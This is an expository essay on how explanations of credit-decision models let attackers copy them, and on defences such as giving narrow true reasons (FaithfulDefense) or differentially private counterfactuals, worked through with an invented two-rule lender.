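# Protecting a model from being copied through its explanations by choosing which true reason to give

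## How an explanation helps someone copy a model

Model extraction means building a working copy of a machine-learning model from its answers to chosen queries. The attacker sends in cases, records the answers, and trains a surrogate model to reproduce them, without ever seeing the original's code, parameters or training data. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed that this works against commercial services. They put their own credit-risk model on the platform BigML, attacked it from outside, and after 1,150 queries had a copy that matched the original on every case they tested.

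BigML returned predictions and confidence scores. An organisation that makes decisions about people, such as a bank refusing a loan, often has to give a reason as well. The reason is meant to help the applicant, but anyone who can apply can get one, and a true reason reveals something about how the model decides. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara, 2025), a review of 57 studies, therefore treats explanations as an additional attack surface.

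Owners want to keep a trained model secret because it has competitive value and because, as Milli, Schmidt and colleagues note in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018), people may find a model easier to game once they know how it works. But some laws and rules require owners to explain decisions made with their models. People in the European Union have a "genuine right to an explanation" of automated decisions that significantly affect them, as its Court of Justice put it in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9*, US lenders must disclose their principal reasons for refusing credit.

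### The exchange between owner and attacker

*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) describes the exchange as a loop. The attacker writes a query, which is a full description of one case, such as a loan applicant's income, age, savings and all the other details on the application form. The owner's system returns a decision. In this setting it gives a reason only for refusals, so the attacker gets more information from a refusal than from an approval. The attacker adds the query and the response to a record, uses the record to choose the next query, and repeats this until the queries run out. The attacker then trains the surrogate on the whole record.

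The query budget is the number of queries the attacker can afford or the owner allows. On a paid prediction service, it depends mostly on price. Tramèr and colleagues found that Google's minimum price in 2016 was 50 cents per thousand queries. A lender that knows who its applicants are could presumably set a much tighter limit. Zhong and colleagues, who gave their simulated attackers 2,000 queries, concede that an attacker with enough queries will build a good surrogate from decisions alone, so a defence can only make copying slower and more expensive.

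Agreement measures how good the copy is. It is the share of test cases x on which the surrogate S and the original f give the same answer, S(x) = f(x). *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs, 2020) calls this measure "fidelity", the usual word in surveys such as *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025). "Agreement" is less confusing here because "faithful" has a separate meaning when applied to reasons.

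Agreement is different from accuracy. If the lender wrongly refuses a reliable borrower, a surrogate with perfect agreement also refuses, while a perfectly accurate one approves. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) connects the two measures to two motives. A thief who wants a usable credit model for free needs only accuracy. Someone doing reconnaissance, such as looking for a way to get a bad application past this particular lender, needs a surrogate that agrees with the lender's model even when that model is wrong.

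How accurate a copy appears also depends on the test cases. Tramèr and colleagues tested their copies both on cases resembling the training data and on cases spread evenly over every possible combination of features. A copy can do well on realistic cases and still lack a branch of a decision tree that few real cases reach. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) raise this problem in *SoK*, their review of 25 attack studies.

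### A lender with two rules

Take an invented lender whose model is a rule set. A condition is a yes-or-no test on one feature, such as "income under 5K". A rule is one or more conditions joined by "and". A rule set answers yes if a case meets every condition of at least one of its rules, and for this lender yes means refuse. Papers call the same thing a decision set, or a formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF). The lender has two rules:

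1. Refuse if income is under 5K.
2. Refuse if the applicant has missed three or more payments and the account is less than two years old.

Everyone else gets the loan. A real lender's model would be bigger, but other kinds of model can also be written in this form. Zhong and colleagues point out that any decision tree or decision list can be converted to a rule set, and that the additive scoring models most common in financial risk scoring can be converted efficiently too. The owner gets yes-or-no conditions from ordinary data by splitting numerical features at thresholds and making one condition for each category of a categorical feature.

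The support of a reason is the number of people in the owner's data who meet every condition in it. Formally, let cap(e, x) equal 1 if person x meets every condition in reason e, and 0 otherwise. The support of e is the sum of cap(e, x) over everyone in the data. The lender has records of 1,000 past applicants, 120 of whom had an income under 5K, so its first rule has a support of 120. Adding a condition to a reason never raises its support, because anyone who meets the longer list of conditions also meets the shorter one.

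Now an attacker applies, posing as a 30-year-old with an income of 4K, no missed payments and a six-year-old account. The lender refuses without giving a reason. The refusal may be due to income, age, or the two together. To find out, the attacker has to vary the income and keep everything else fixed. Say the lender approves the same person at 68K. The attacker then repeatedly halves the gap and is approved at 36K, 20K, 12K, 8K, 6K and 5K, so the threshold is above 4K and no higher than 5K. This takes eight queries in total and finds the threshold for only one profile. It could be different for a 50-year-old, or for someone with a new account.

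Suppose instead that the lender answers the first query with a refusal and the rule behind it, that income is under 5K. From one query, the attacker now knows that the lender will refuse every possible applicant below that line, whatever their age, savings or payment history. This is what Zhong and colleagues mean when they write that explanations "tend to reveal whole subspaces". A surrogate that approves everybody agrees with the lender on at most 88 per cent of the 1,000 past applicants, because it is wrong about all 120 in the first rule. Once the attacker adds the stated rule, the surrogate is wrong only about the people whom the second rule alone refuses. Zhong and colleagues' simulated attackers likewise predict a refusal for any case that matches a reason already on record, and use the trained surrogate for the rest.

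The reason also helps the attacker choose better queries. Another application at 3K would now waste a query, but one at 5,001, with the other details unchanged, tests the model just past the stated boundary. One of the attack strategies in Zhong and colleagues' experiments generates queries this way, by moving one feature slightly past the boundary in the last reason. The attacker can then use the remaining queries to look for the second rule. The format of the reason is also a clue, since a reason phrased as conditions suggests that the model consists of rules.

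A decision given without a reason reveals only how the model treats that one case, unless the attacker knows something about the model's general shape. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) works out how much more an attacker can infer by knowing that the model is linear, meaning that a straight boundary separates refusals from approvals. Any case lying between refused cases must then be a refusal too, and the attacker can combine refusals with approvals to work out the decisions for further cases they never submitted. A fair estimate of what a reason reveals must therefore exclude what the decisions had already revealed.

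### Four kinds of explanation

A rule explanation lists conditions that the case meets and that are enough for the decision. It gives the attacker a region of inputs that get the same decision, along with the region's edges. A rule taken from the model itself has no exceptions, so the attacker can trust it fully. Anchors, a method for explaining models whose workings are hidden, builds an if-then rule by testing altered copies of the case, and such a rule can have exceptions. The rule therefore comes with two scores, precision and coverage. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) defines precision as the proportion of altered copies that fit the rule and keep the original prediction, and coverage as the number of cases in the data that satisfy the rule, which is its support.

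A feature attribution is a score for how much each feature mattered to one decision. The refused 30-year-old might see a high score for income and a low one for account age. The two dominant methods are LIME, which runs the model on altered copies of the case and fits a simple linear model to the results, and SHAP, which divides the prediction among the features according to what each contributes. An attacker can vary the high-scoring features first, as Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2023) do in *AUTOLYCUS*, an attack built on LIME and SHAP. But a high score for income does not show that the cutoff is 5K. Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress in *CUTPURSE* that SHAP supplies no thresholds. LIME does supply some, but by default they are quartiles of the explainer's background data and do not depend on the model. If a quarter of the people in that data earn less than 18K, LIME may report "income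 under 18K" to an applicant whom the lender refused under a 5K rule.

A counterfactual explanation describes a nearby case that would have received the other decision, such as "with an income of 5K, the lender would have approved you." One query therefore gives the attacker a second case with a known decision, on the other side of the boundary. If the owner always returns the nearest such case, the attacker also learns that every case closer than the counterfactual gets the original decision. Otto and colleagues prove that a single exact counterfactual can reveal an entire linear model when "nearest" means ordinary straight-line distance. The shortest path to a straight boundary meets it at a right angle, so the counterfactual fixes both a point on the boundary and the boundary's direction. Under distance measures with corners, such as the sum of the changes in each feature, their bound rises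 to one more counterfactual than there are features.

A gradient records how fast the model's score changes as each feature changes. In a linear model the score is a weighted sum of the features and the gradient is the list of weights, so one gradient query is enough to learn the model, as Milli and colleagues observe. They also prove that gradients greatly reduce the number of queries needed to learn small neural networks. A gradient would be useless for copying the two-rule lender, because the decision jumps at 5K and is flat on either side, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The risk from an explanation therefore depends on the model as well as on the type of explanation, and Oksuz and colleagues conclude in their 2026 review that no family of explanation is uniformly unsafe.

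### Three positions and four questions

Zhong and colleagues think the owner can protect the model and still give true explanations. Their method, FaithfulDefense, gives the applicant a short, true reason that applies to as few other people as possible. For example, the lender might mention the applicant's age along with the income. A second camp would protect the model by altering explanations, usually by adding noise, or by withholding part of them, and accepts that the applicant then gets a less exact or less complete explanation. A third camp thinks the applicant should hear more than a bare true reason, even if the owner loses some secrecy, because the applicant may want to check the decision, contest it or do better next time.

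Much of the disagreement is about facts. One open question is how much explanations add to what an attacker can learn from decisions alone. If they add very little, owners have a weak case for narrowing or blurring them. Another is whether narrow reasons slow an attacker, and by how many queries. The law matters too, because a reason that protects the model is useless to a lender if a regulator or a court finds it inadequate. It also matters whether anyone outside the company can check how it chose the reason. An owner free to pick among true reasons could pick the one that protects the model or the one least likely to prompt a complaint, and the applicant couldn't tell which from the explanation.

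## The case for giving a narrow true reason

Zhong and colleagues want organisations to make high-stakes decisions with models that people can read, and to give completely true reasons for those decisions. They fear that companies will avoid readable models if outsiders can easily copy them, so they designed FaithfulDefense to remove that worry.

### Why advocates of readable models defend secrecy

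The argument for readable models is older than FaithfulDefense. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. People usually explain a black box by training a simpler model to imitate it and taking the explanation from the simpler model. Rudin, who later co-wrote the FaithfulDefense paper, objects that the imitation can't be perfect, because if it were, the owner could use it instead of the original. If the two models agree on 90 per cent of cases, 10 per cent of the explanations are wrong, and the people who receive them can't tell which.

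Rudin objects even to explanations that closely match a model's outputs. Someone could use race to imitate a score for the risk of reoffending quite well, because race correlates with age and criminal history. But if the score uses only age and criminal history, the explanation "because of your race" would misdescribe how it works.

The owner of an interpretable model, such as a short rule set, can read the reason for a decision directly from the model. The usual worry is that such models are less accurate. Rudin wrote in 2018 that she had never found a high-stakes application that needed a black box, and Zhong and colleagues found only small differences in accuracy on three credit datasets. They compared a rule set with gradient-boosted trees, a method that combines many decision trees. On the largest dataset, with about 10,000 borrowers, the rule set classified 71.3 per cent of test cases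 correctly, against 73 per cent for the boosted trees. It equalled or beat the boosted trees on the other two, but those test sets had only about 200 and 96 people. On the smallest, its lead of 84.4 per cent to 83.3 amounts to one person. These results suggest that an interpretable model is a reasonable choice for credit, though a lender with a very large loan book might still care about the 1.7-point difference on the largest dataset.

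If readable models are about as good, somebody has to explain why companies don't use them. Rudin's answer is money, and the example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, three rules predict arrests about equally well:

1. The person is aged 18 to 20 and male.
2. The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences.
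3. The person has more than three prior offences.

There is no obvious way to charge for a model small enough to fit on a postcard. Rudin saw policy as the only solution, and suggested forbidding black boxes wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Developers could then get a lump sum for a model that everyone may use. A weaker proposal would only require sellers of black boxes to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

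Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018) ran into the same difficulty in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*. The credit-scoring company FICO had invited researchers to build an explainable model of loan defaults. The team, which included Rudin, submitted a fully readable model that was as accurate as the alternatives they tried, but admitted that FICO might not want to release it. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) asked what tools lenders would want "in a future world without such secrecy".

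Zhong and colleagues take the secrecy as given. They argue that if companies can't protect an interpretable model, some will keep using black boxes with unfaithful explanations, and the people refused will be worse off than if they had got a true reason from a secret model. They have no data on how many companies think this way. The three arrest rules show why a company might, since three people flagged under different rules could reconstruct the whole model if the owner told each of them the rule that applied.

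The applicant and the attacker read the same words, so giving a narrow reason makes sense only if they need different things from it. Zhong and colleagues say that the method does not aim to provide recourse, but they expect applicants to use the reason to check their data, appeal against faulty logic, consider legal action or improve their situation. Much of this concerns only the applicant's own case. An applicant can check whether the lender has the right income on file without knowing whether it would also refuse a 50-year-old on the same income, which is what the attacker wants to know.

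But the applicant does lose something. Suppose the reason mentions renting, which the model ignores, and the lender has wrongly recorded the applicant as a tenant. The applicant can get the record corrected and will still be refused.

### What counts as a faithful reason

Let f be the owner's rule set, q a refused case, and f_r one of the rules that q meets. A reason e is a set of conditions. Zhong and colleagues call e a faithful explanation for q if f_r ⊆ e, meaning that the reason contains every condition of that rule and possibly others. As written, the definition doesn't require the added conditions to be true of the applicant, but the method only picks from conditions that are.

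Anyone who meets every condition in e also meets every condition in f_r, and the model refuses everyone who meets f_r. So everyone who fits the reason is guaranteed the same decision, including people who have never applied.

A new applicant to the lender with two rules is 19, earns 4K, rents, and has 3K in savings and no missed payments. The income rule applies, so "income under 5K" is a faithful reason, and so is "income under 5K and aged 20 or under". "Aged 20 or under and renting" is not faithful, even though both parts are true of the applicant, because the lender approves plenty of young tenants.

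A faithful reason doesn't have to be complete. If a model has one rule for refusing people with low incomes and another for refusing people who are unemployed, and both apply to an applicant, the model's owner can give either as the reason. Zhong and colleagues propose attaching a notice that there may be other reasons for the refusal, so that applicants don't assume the reason they received is the only one.

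The obvious complaint is that the lender's model never looks at age. Zhong and colleagues answer that the lender could have written the same model differently. Take the rule "income under 5K" and replace it with two:

- Refuse if income is under 5K and the applicant is aged 20 or under.
- Refuse if income is under 5K and the applicant is over 20.

Everyone with an income under 5K meets one of these two rules, and nobody else meets either, so the new model makes the same decision as the old one in every case. "Income under 5K and aged 20 or under" is a rule in the new model. If stating a rule of the model is faithful, they argue, then this reason is faithful too, because the owner was always free to split the rule before explaining it. The lender can get longer reasons, such as "income under 5K, aged 20 or under, and renting", by splitting the rule for younger applicants again, into tenants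 and everyone else.

The argument shows that no one could tell the two models apart by their decisions, but not that age had anything to do with the refusal. The lender could just as well split the income rule by the first letter of the applicant's surname, and the reason "income under 5K and a surname beginning with M" would be faithful by the same definition.

Narrow reasons are in tension with Rudin's earlier complaint about explanations that name features the model doesn't use. Unlike an imitation model, a narrow reason can't be wrong about anyone. But Zhong and colleagues also write that the law requires explanations to reveal the reasoning the model actually used, and their definition requires less than that. It guarantees that the reason contains the true rule, but not that the applicant can tell which of the conditions make up the rule.

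An owner could close some of this gap by running the rewritten model. Instead of splitting any rules, the owner can add each reason it gives out to the rule set as an extra rule. Everyone who meets the extra rule was already being refused, so no decision changes, and every stated reason is then literally a rule in the model. The owner gives up nothing by doing this, which suggests that the splitting argument requires little.

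### Which rule to state, and what to add to it

The owner chooses which rule to state, if the applicant meets several, and which conditions to add to it. For example, an applicant with an income of 4K, four missed payments and a one-year-old account meets both of the lender's rules. The lender could base the reason on income or on the payment record, then narrow it with age, renting or anything else on the form that is true of the applicant.

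Zhong and colleagues first set out both choices as a single problem:

minimise supp(e) over all faithful reasons e, subject to |e| ≤ l

Here supp(e) is the support of the reason e, |e| is the number of conditions in it, and l is a limit that the owner sets. Support is a rough estimate of how much information the reason gives away, because it counts people in the owner's data and an attacker can invent applicants who resemble none of them.

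They then fix the rule and optimise only what goes with it:

minimise supp(rule + added conditions), subject to |added conditions| ≤ l

They describe this as a slight modification, but the limit now applies only to the conditions added to a rule, not to the total. With l = 3, the original version allows three conditions in total, so a reason built on the missed-payments rule, which already has two, has room for one more. The modified version allows three more, and the applicant gets a reason with five conditions. But the modified version can always at least state the rule, while the original permits no reason based on a rule longer than the limit.

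The modified version also drops the choice of rule. Zhong and colleagues start from "one of the rules" that the applicant meets and don't say how to pick it. An owner who wanted the narrowest reason under the original limit could take each rule the applicant meets, add conditions until it reaches that limit, and keep the resulting reason with the lowest support.

Rudin had earlier worked with other researchers on finding reasons that apply to many people. Chen and colleagues told a hypothetical borrower that the model predicted a high risk of default for all 700 people in the data with an external risk estimate below 63 and a revolving-credit burden above 73. They wanted reasons that held across customers, because a reason that applies to one borrower but not the next could damage trust. *Globally-Consistent Rule-Based Summary-Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Rudin and Shaposhnik,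 2023) presents several algorithms for finding reasons that are consistent in this way. A broad reason is short and shows applicants that the lender treats many people alike, but the same qualities would make it useful to an attacker.

Chen and colleagues also give a weaker guarantee. They require only that nobody in the existing data who meets the conditions gets the other prediction, so a future borrower could be an exception. A faithful reason in the 2025 sense has no exceptions, because it contains a rule of the model.

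### Why this is a coverage problem

Finding the added conditions that leave the fewest people is equivalent to a well-studied problem called maximum coverage, in which you choose at most k sets from a collection so that their union contains as many elements as possible. Zhong and colleagues give a short proof of the equivalence.

Let B be the people in the owner's data who meet the rule. For the income rule, B has 120 members. For each condition c that is true of the applicant and not already in the rule, let X(c) be the people in B who fail c.

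1. A person in B fits the longer reason only if they meet every added condition.
2. So the reason excludes a person as soon as they fail at least one added condition. The excluded people are therefore the union of the sets X(c) for the conditions added. This is De Morgan's law: the people outside an intersection are the union of the people outside each part.
3. Everyone in B either fits the longer reason or is excluded from it. Its support is therefore |B| minus the size of that union.
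4. |B| is fixed once the owner has chosen the rule. The support is smallest exactly when the union is largest.

So choosing at most l added conditions to minimise support is the same as choosing at most l of the sets X(c) to maximise their union.

Any maximum coverage problem can also be translated into the owner's problem. Each element becomes a person, each set becomes a condition, and a person fails a condition exactly when their element belongs to that set. So the owner's problem is as hard as maximum coverage, which is NP-hard. Nobody knows a method that always finds the best answer quickly as the problem grows, and most computer scientists believe there isn't one.

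The difficulty is mostly theoretical for short reasons. With 100 conditions to choose from and a limit of three, there are 161,700 combinations, and a computer can try them all. With a limit of five there are about 75 million, and the number grows steeply as the limit rises.

### The lender's best reason

Of the 120 people under the income rule, 30 are aged 20 or under, 50 rent, and 70 have savings under 5K. The 19-year-old applicant meets all three conditions. The lender will add at most two of them.

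| Added to "income under 5K" | People left | People excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 120 | 0 |
| Aged 20 or under | 30 | 90 |
| Renting | 50 | 70 |
| Savings under 5K | 70 | 50 |
| Aged 20 or under, renting | 12 | 108 |
| Aged 20 or under, savings under 5K | 20 | 100 |
| Renting, savings under 5K | 35 | 85 |

The quickest way to choose is greedily. The lender adds the condition that excludes the most people, then the one that excludes the most of those who remain, and so on up to the limit. Age excludes 90 of the 120 people, so it comes first. Of the 30 left, renting excludes 18 and savings excludes 10, so the lender adds renting. The reason becomes "income under 5K, aged 20 or under, and renting", which fits 12 people. No other pair in the table excludes more.

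Renting on its own excludes 70 people, but it excludes only 18 more once age is in the reason. The more conditions a reason already has, the fewer new people another condition can exclude. This property is called submodularity, and it is why greedy choice has a guarantee.

### What the greedy guarantee covers

Chekuri (2018) proves the guarantee in *CS 583*, a set of lecture notes on approximation algorithms. Suppose the best l conditions together exclude OPT people, and greedy choice has so far excluded y. Then at least OPT − y of the people the best conditions exclude have not yet been excluded. Those l conditions would exclude all of them, so at least one of the l must exclude at least (OPT − y)/l. Greedy choice takes the condition that excludes the most remaining people, so it excludes at least that many. Each step closes at least 1/l of the remaining gap to OPT, so after l steps the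 gap is at most (1 − 1/l)^l × OPT.

With two added conditions, greedy choice is guaranteed to exclude at least 75 per cent as many people as the best pair. With three, the guarantee is about 70 per cent. As the limit on added conditions grows, it falls towards 1 − 1/e, about 63 per cent, where e is the number 2.718, not the reason e. In 1998, Feige proved in *A Threshold of ln n for Approximating Set Cover* that no efficient method can guarantee a better fraction in general unless P = NP, which would mean that problems of this kind could be solved efficiently.

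Zhong and colleagues cite the 1 − 1/e figure as a measure of how close greedy choice comes to the best solution. The figure applies to the number of people excluded. The owner cares about the number left, because those are the people the attacker learns something about from the reason, and the guarantee is much weaker for that number. Suppose the best choice would exclude 118 of the 120 people and leave 2. The 1 − 1/e figure guarantees only that greedy choice excludes about 75, which could leave 45. The tighter figure for two added conditions guarantees that it excludes 89, which could still leave 31.

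The bad case can happen. A different applicant under the income rule might be self-employed, have no dependants and have applied online. Being self-employed excludes 59 of the 120 people, and having no dependants excludes a different 59. Applying online excludes 60, half of them from each of those groups. The best pair is self-employment and no dependants, which leaves 2 people. But greedy choice starts with applying online, because it excludes the most people. Either of the other conditions then excludes only 29 more, so the reason fits 31 people, more than fifteen times as many as the best pair.

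Sviridenko, Vondrák and Ward (2013), in *Optimal approximation for submodular and supermodular optimization with bounded curvature*, note that for minimisation problems of this general type, the simple greedy method does not stay within any constant factor of the best answer. *Maximizing Non-Monotone DR-Submodular Functions with Cardinality Constraints* (2016) cites a stronger result, that approximating such problems within any constant factor is hard for every method. The search for a narrow reason shows why. If some allowed set of conditions excluded everyone in the data, the minimum would be zero. A method that promised to stay within, for example, ten times the minimum would then have to find such a set, which would mean solving set cover, another NP-hard problem.

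Sviridenko and colleagues give guarantees for minimisation when the groups that the conditions exclude have limited overlap. The guarantees disappear if any condition excludes only people whom the others already exclude. Credit data probably contain many such conditions, since low income, low savings and renting tend to go together.

Greedy choice may still do well in practice, and it finds the best pair in the lender's example. But an owner who relies on it should check the support of the reasons it selects.

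### Exact solutions and random additions

An owner who wants the narrowest reason every time can use integer programming, in which a solver searches for the best assignment of whole numbers to a set of variables. Let v_j be 1 if the owner adds condition j and 0 if not. Let u_i be 1 if the reason excludes person i and 0 if not. Let d_ij be 1 if person i fails condition j and 0 otherwise. The problem is then:

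maximise Σ u_i over everyone in B, subject to Σ v_j ≤ l and u_i ≤ Σ d_ij v_j for each person i

The limit on Σ v_j caps the number of added conditions. The other constraint lets the solver count a person as excluded only if the reason contains at least one condition that the person fails. Zhong and colleagues write x_ij instead of d_ij in this formula, but elsewhere in their paper x_ij = 1 means that the person meets the condition, so anyone implementing the formula as printed needs to reverse those values.

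The paper reports that a solver usually takes seconds, while greedy choice usually takes less than a tenth of a second. It caps the solver at three minutes and suggests greedy choice for cases where the solver performs poorly. For the 19-year-old, both methods choose age and renting. For the self-employed applicant, the solver would find the pair that leaves 2.

The best solution sometimes uses fewer conditions than the limit allows. Say the limit is four, and all 12 people who fit "income under 5K, aged 20 or under, and renting" also have savings under 5K. Adding the savings condition would exclude nobody, so the solver may leave it out. Zhong and colleagues therefore offer a variant, FaithfulDefense IP-RA, that fills the unused places with randomly chosen conditions that are true of the applicant. Their greedy version does this too.

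These extra conditions don't lower the support, but they can still protect the model. If the reason leaves out savings, an attacker learns that the lender would refuse a young tenant on a low income with 50K in the bank. No such person is in the lender's data, but an attacker can easily invent one. Adding the savings condition excludes that case, so the attacker has to query the model about it. The applicant, however, gets a longer reason that explains the refusal no better.

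### Reusing earlier reasons

Narrow reasons would protect little if the owner produced a new one for every query. Suppose the attacker follows the 19-year-old with an 18-year-old who also has a low income and rents, but has 20K in savings. If the lender looks for a new reason, it might use "savings of 5K or more" as a condition. Of the 30 people under the income rule who are aged 20 or under, 20 have savings under 5K, so only 10 meet both the age and savings conditions. The lender would choose this reason because it is narrower than the first, which fits 12 people. But the attacker would then have two reasons, which together could cover up to 10 more people than the first alone.

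Zhong and colleagues avoid this by keeping a history of every reason given. When the model refuses an applicant, the owner checks the history for a reason that fits and, if there is one, gives only that. Otherwise, the owner works out a new reason and adds it to the history. The 18-year-old earns under 5K, is under 20 and rents, so the lender repeats the reason it gave the 19-year-old. The attacker already knew that anyone fitting that reason would be refused, so they learn nothing from the query.

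The repeated reason is still faithful because it contains a complete rule and the new applicant meets every condition in it. For the method to work against an attacker with several accounts, the owner has to keep one history for everybody.

That makes a person's reason depend on who was refused before them. If the 18-year-old had applied first, the lender would have mentioned savings instead of renting, even though the model and the applicant's details would have been the same.

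Reusing reasons also conflicts with keeping them narrow. A narrow reason reveals less to the attacker than a broad one, but it fits fewer later applicants, so the owner has to issue new reasons more often. The method minimises the support of each new reason separately and doesn't look for the set of reasons that would reveal least over a long series of queries.

### What the length limit is for

If explanations could be any length, the owner would do best to list every condition that is true of the applicant. Adding conditions never raises support, so the full list always has the lowest support possible. It is also faithful, because it includes the conditions of the rule. This reason amounts to "people exactly like you are refused", and Zhong and colleagues give nearly the same sentence as an example of an explanation specific enough to reveal almost nothing. It would protect the model very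 well, but the applicant would learn nothing beyond the fact that they were refused.

A reason that lists nearly everything on the application form can still meet the definition of faithful, so the number of conditions the lender may add has to be limited. If the lender may add only two, the applicant at least knows that the income rule is one of three conditions. A short reason is also easier to read, which is why Zhong and colleagues introduce the limit.

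How well this works depends on how many conditions the reason can include. Zhong and colleagues tried limits of three, five and seven. If each added condition is true of about half of the remaining people, three conditions reduce the lender's 120 people to 15, five to about 4, and seven to about 1. With seven, the lender would again be describing people almost exactly like the applicant, just in fewer words.

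The kind of condition matters too. The owner decides where to split numerical features and which categories to use, and just one condition, such as a postcode or an unusual occupation, could single out a person in the data. Limiting the length of a reason would not prevent this. Banning such fine conditions or requiring a minimum support for every reason would, but the method does neither.

### Scoring models and decision trees

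Many lenders don't use rule sets. To apply FaithfulDefense to another kind of model, the owner has to turn it into rules first.

With a decision tree this is simple. Each path from the top of the tree to a refusal becomes a rule, and the tests along the path become its conditions. A scoring model takes another step. Zhong and colleagues consider generalised additive models, which give each feature its own score and add the scores together:

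score = w₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_p(x_p)

In practice each f_j is usually a step function that divides the feature into bins and gives each bin a fixed number of points. The owner can build a tree that branches on the bins of one feature, then on those of the next, to a depth of at most p. A branch can stop early if the remaining features can no longer change the decision.

Suppose the lender replaces its two rules with a points system. An income under 5K scores 3 points, an income from 5K up to 20K scores 1, and a higher income scores 0. Three or more missed payments add 2 points, and an account less than two years old adds 1. The lender refuses anyone with 3 points or more. If the tree branches on income, then missed payments, then account age, it produces three rules:

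1. Refuse if income is under 5K. (The branch stops here, because 3 points are already enough.)
2. Refuse if income is from 5K up to 20K and the applicant has missed three or more payments.
3. Refuse if income is 20K or more, the applicant has missed three or more payments, and the account is less than two years old.

The conversion is efficient only if the model is sparse, with few features and few steps. Ten features with five bins each could give nearly ten million paths. Early stopping usually greatly reduces this number, but the owner can't know by how much without building the tree.

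The paths of a tree never overlap, so each refused applicant meets exactly one rule and the owner cannot choose which rule to state. The owner can still choose the order in which the tree tests the features, and the rules depend on that order. An applicant who earns 30K, has missed four payments and has a new account meets the rule that lists "income is 20K or more" among its conditions. Anyone with the same payment record and a new account would be refused at any income, but this applicant might well think that the lender objects to their high income. If the tree had tested missed payments first and account age next, the path would have ended there and the rule would not have mentioned income. The points and the decisions are the same in both trees, and both reasons are faithful under the definition.

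## The case for altering or withholding explanations

FaithfulDefense needs a rule to start from, and many models don't have one. A neural network reaches its decisions through thousands of weights, and its owner can't read a short "refuse if" rule from them. The owner can still explain a decision by probing the network from outside, as LIME and SHAP do, or by searching for a counterfactual, but these methods don't provide a set of true rules to choose from. The owner can instead alter the explanation before releasing it, by adding noise, blurring it or cutting it short, or withhold it.

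Altering or withholding explanations works for any kind of model, because it happens after the model has made its decision. Rudin would tell the owner of a neural network to replace it with a readable model, but a company that classifies images or has built its product around a network may not have a readable replacement that is good enough.

Some altered explanations also come with a formal privacy guarantee, which a narrow reason lacks because its support has no fixed relation to the number of queries an attacker needs. The guarantee limits what anyone can infer, even with methods not yet invented, and the owner can set its strength with a single number. Most of these guarantees are forms of differential privacy, so the case for them depends on exactly what differential privacy protects.

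### What differential privacy protects

Suppose a researcher wants to know how many people have hidden a debt from a lender. Few would admit it, so the researcher asks each person to flip a coin in private and answer truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they flip again and say yes for heads and no for tails. Someone who has hidden a debt then says yes 75 per cent of the time, and someone who hasn't says yes 25 per cent of the time. A yes therefore suggests that a person has hidden a debt but doesn't prove it. The researcher can still estimate the share of people who have. If 40 per cent say yes, the true share p satisfies 0.25 + 0.5p = 0.4, so about 30 per cent have hidden a debt.

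In this survey, any answer is at most three times as likely from one kind of person as from the other. Differential privacy turns that ratio into a definition. Nguyen, Lai and colleagues (2023), in *XRAND*, give the version that fits the survey, called local differential privacy because each person randomises their own answer. A random procedure A satisfies it if, for any two inputs x and x′ and every possible output O:

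Pr[A(x) = O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(x′) = O]

The survey has a ratio of 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. A smaller ε means more privacy. When ε is zero, the output has the same probabilities whatever the input, so the answers are useless.

Private training usually relies on a central version of the definition, where x and x′ are whole datasets that differ in one person's record and the output is the trained model. Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights in steps, and each record contributes to the adjustments. The standard private method, DP-SGD, limits the size of each record's contribution, averages the contributions, and adds random noise before adjusting the weights. Because each contribution is limited, the noise can hide whether a particular person was in the data. The guarantee usually also allows a very small probability of failure.

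The guarantee carries over to anything the owner computes from the private model alone. In their 2026 review, Oksuz and colleagues credit Patel and co-authors with applying this to explanations, which can't weaken the protection of the training data if they use only a privately trained model. If the explainer also uses real records, as SHAP does when past customers serve as its background data, those records need separate protection.

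Differential privacy does not keep the model secret. Suppose the lender trains a differentially private model on its 1,000 past applicants and gets the rule "refuse if income is under 5K". The guarantee implies that the lender would probably have got much the same rule if any one applicant had been left out. That would still be true if the lender published the rule, so the guarantee doesn't imply that the rule is hard to discover. Oksuz and colleagues write that a differentially private model "can still be functionally extracted". *Model Privacy* (Wang, Yang and Ding, 2025) also distinguishes attacks that steal trained models from attacks on datasets, which are the usual concern of differential privacy.

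Private training doesn't protect the person now applying for the loan either, because their form was not in the training data. Oksuz and colleagues describe attacks that reconstruct someone's details from a leaked SHAP report, and these work even if the model has memorised nobody's data.

Differential privacy can still hinder a copier in two ways, both of which researchers have tried. The noise may happen to spoil the data that the copier collects, or the owner may use the definition to protect a fact about the model instead of a fact about a person.

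### Private counterfactuals

Ezzeddine, Ayoub and Giordano (2024), in *Knowledge Distillation-Based Model Extraction Attack using GAN-based Private Counterfactual Explanations*, added the noise to the program that generates counterfactuals. The program has two neural networks that train against each other. The generator changes a case so that it should get the other decision, and the discriminator learns to distinguish the changed cases from real ones, which pushes the generator to make them realistic. To make the counterfactuals private, they limited each training example's influence on the generator and added noise during training, so that it would not reproduce real people's records.

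Oksuz and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew nothing about the training data and sent the model 1,000 randomly generated cases. The attacker trained a surrogate in two ways, each with ordinary counterfactuals, private ones or none. The researchers report that ordinary counterfactuals made the surrogate a better copy, while private ones brought its agreement with the original model back towards the level reached without counterfactuals.

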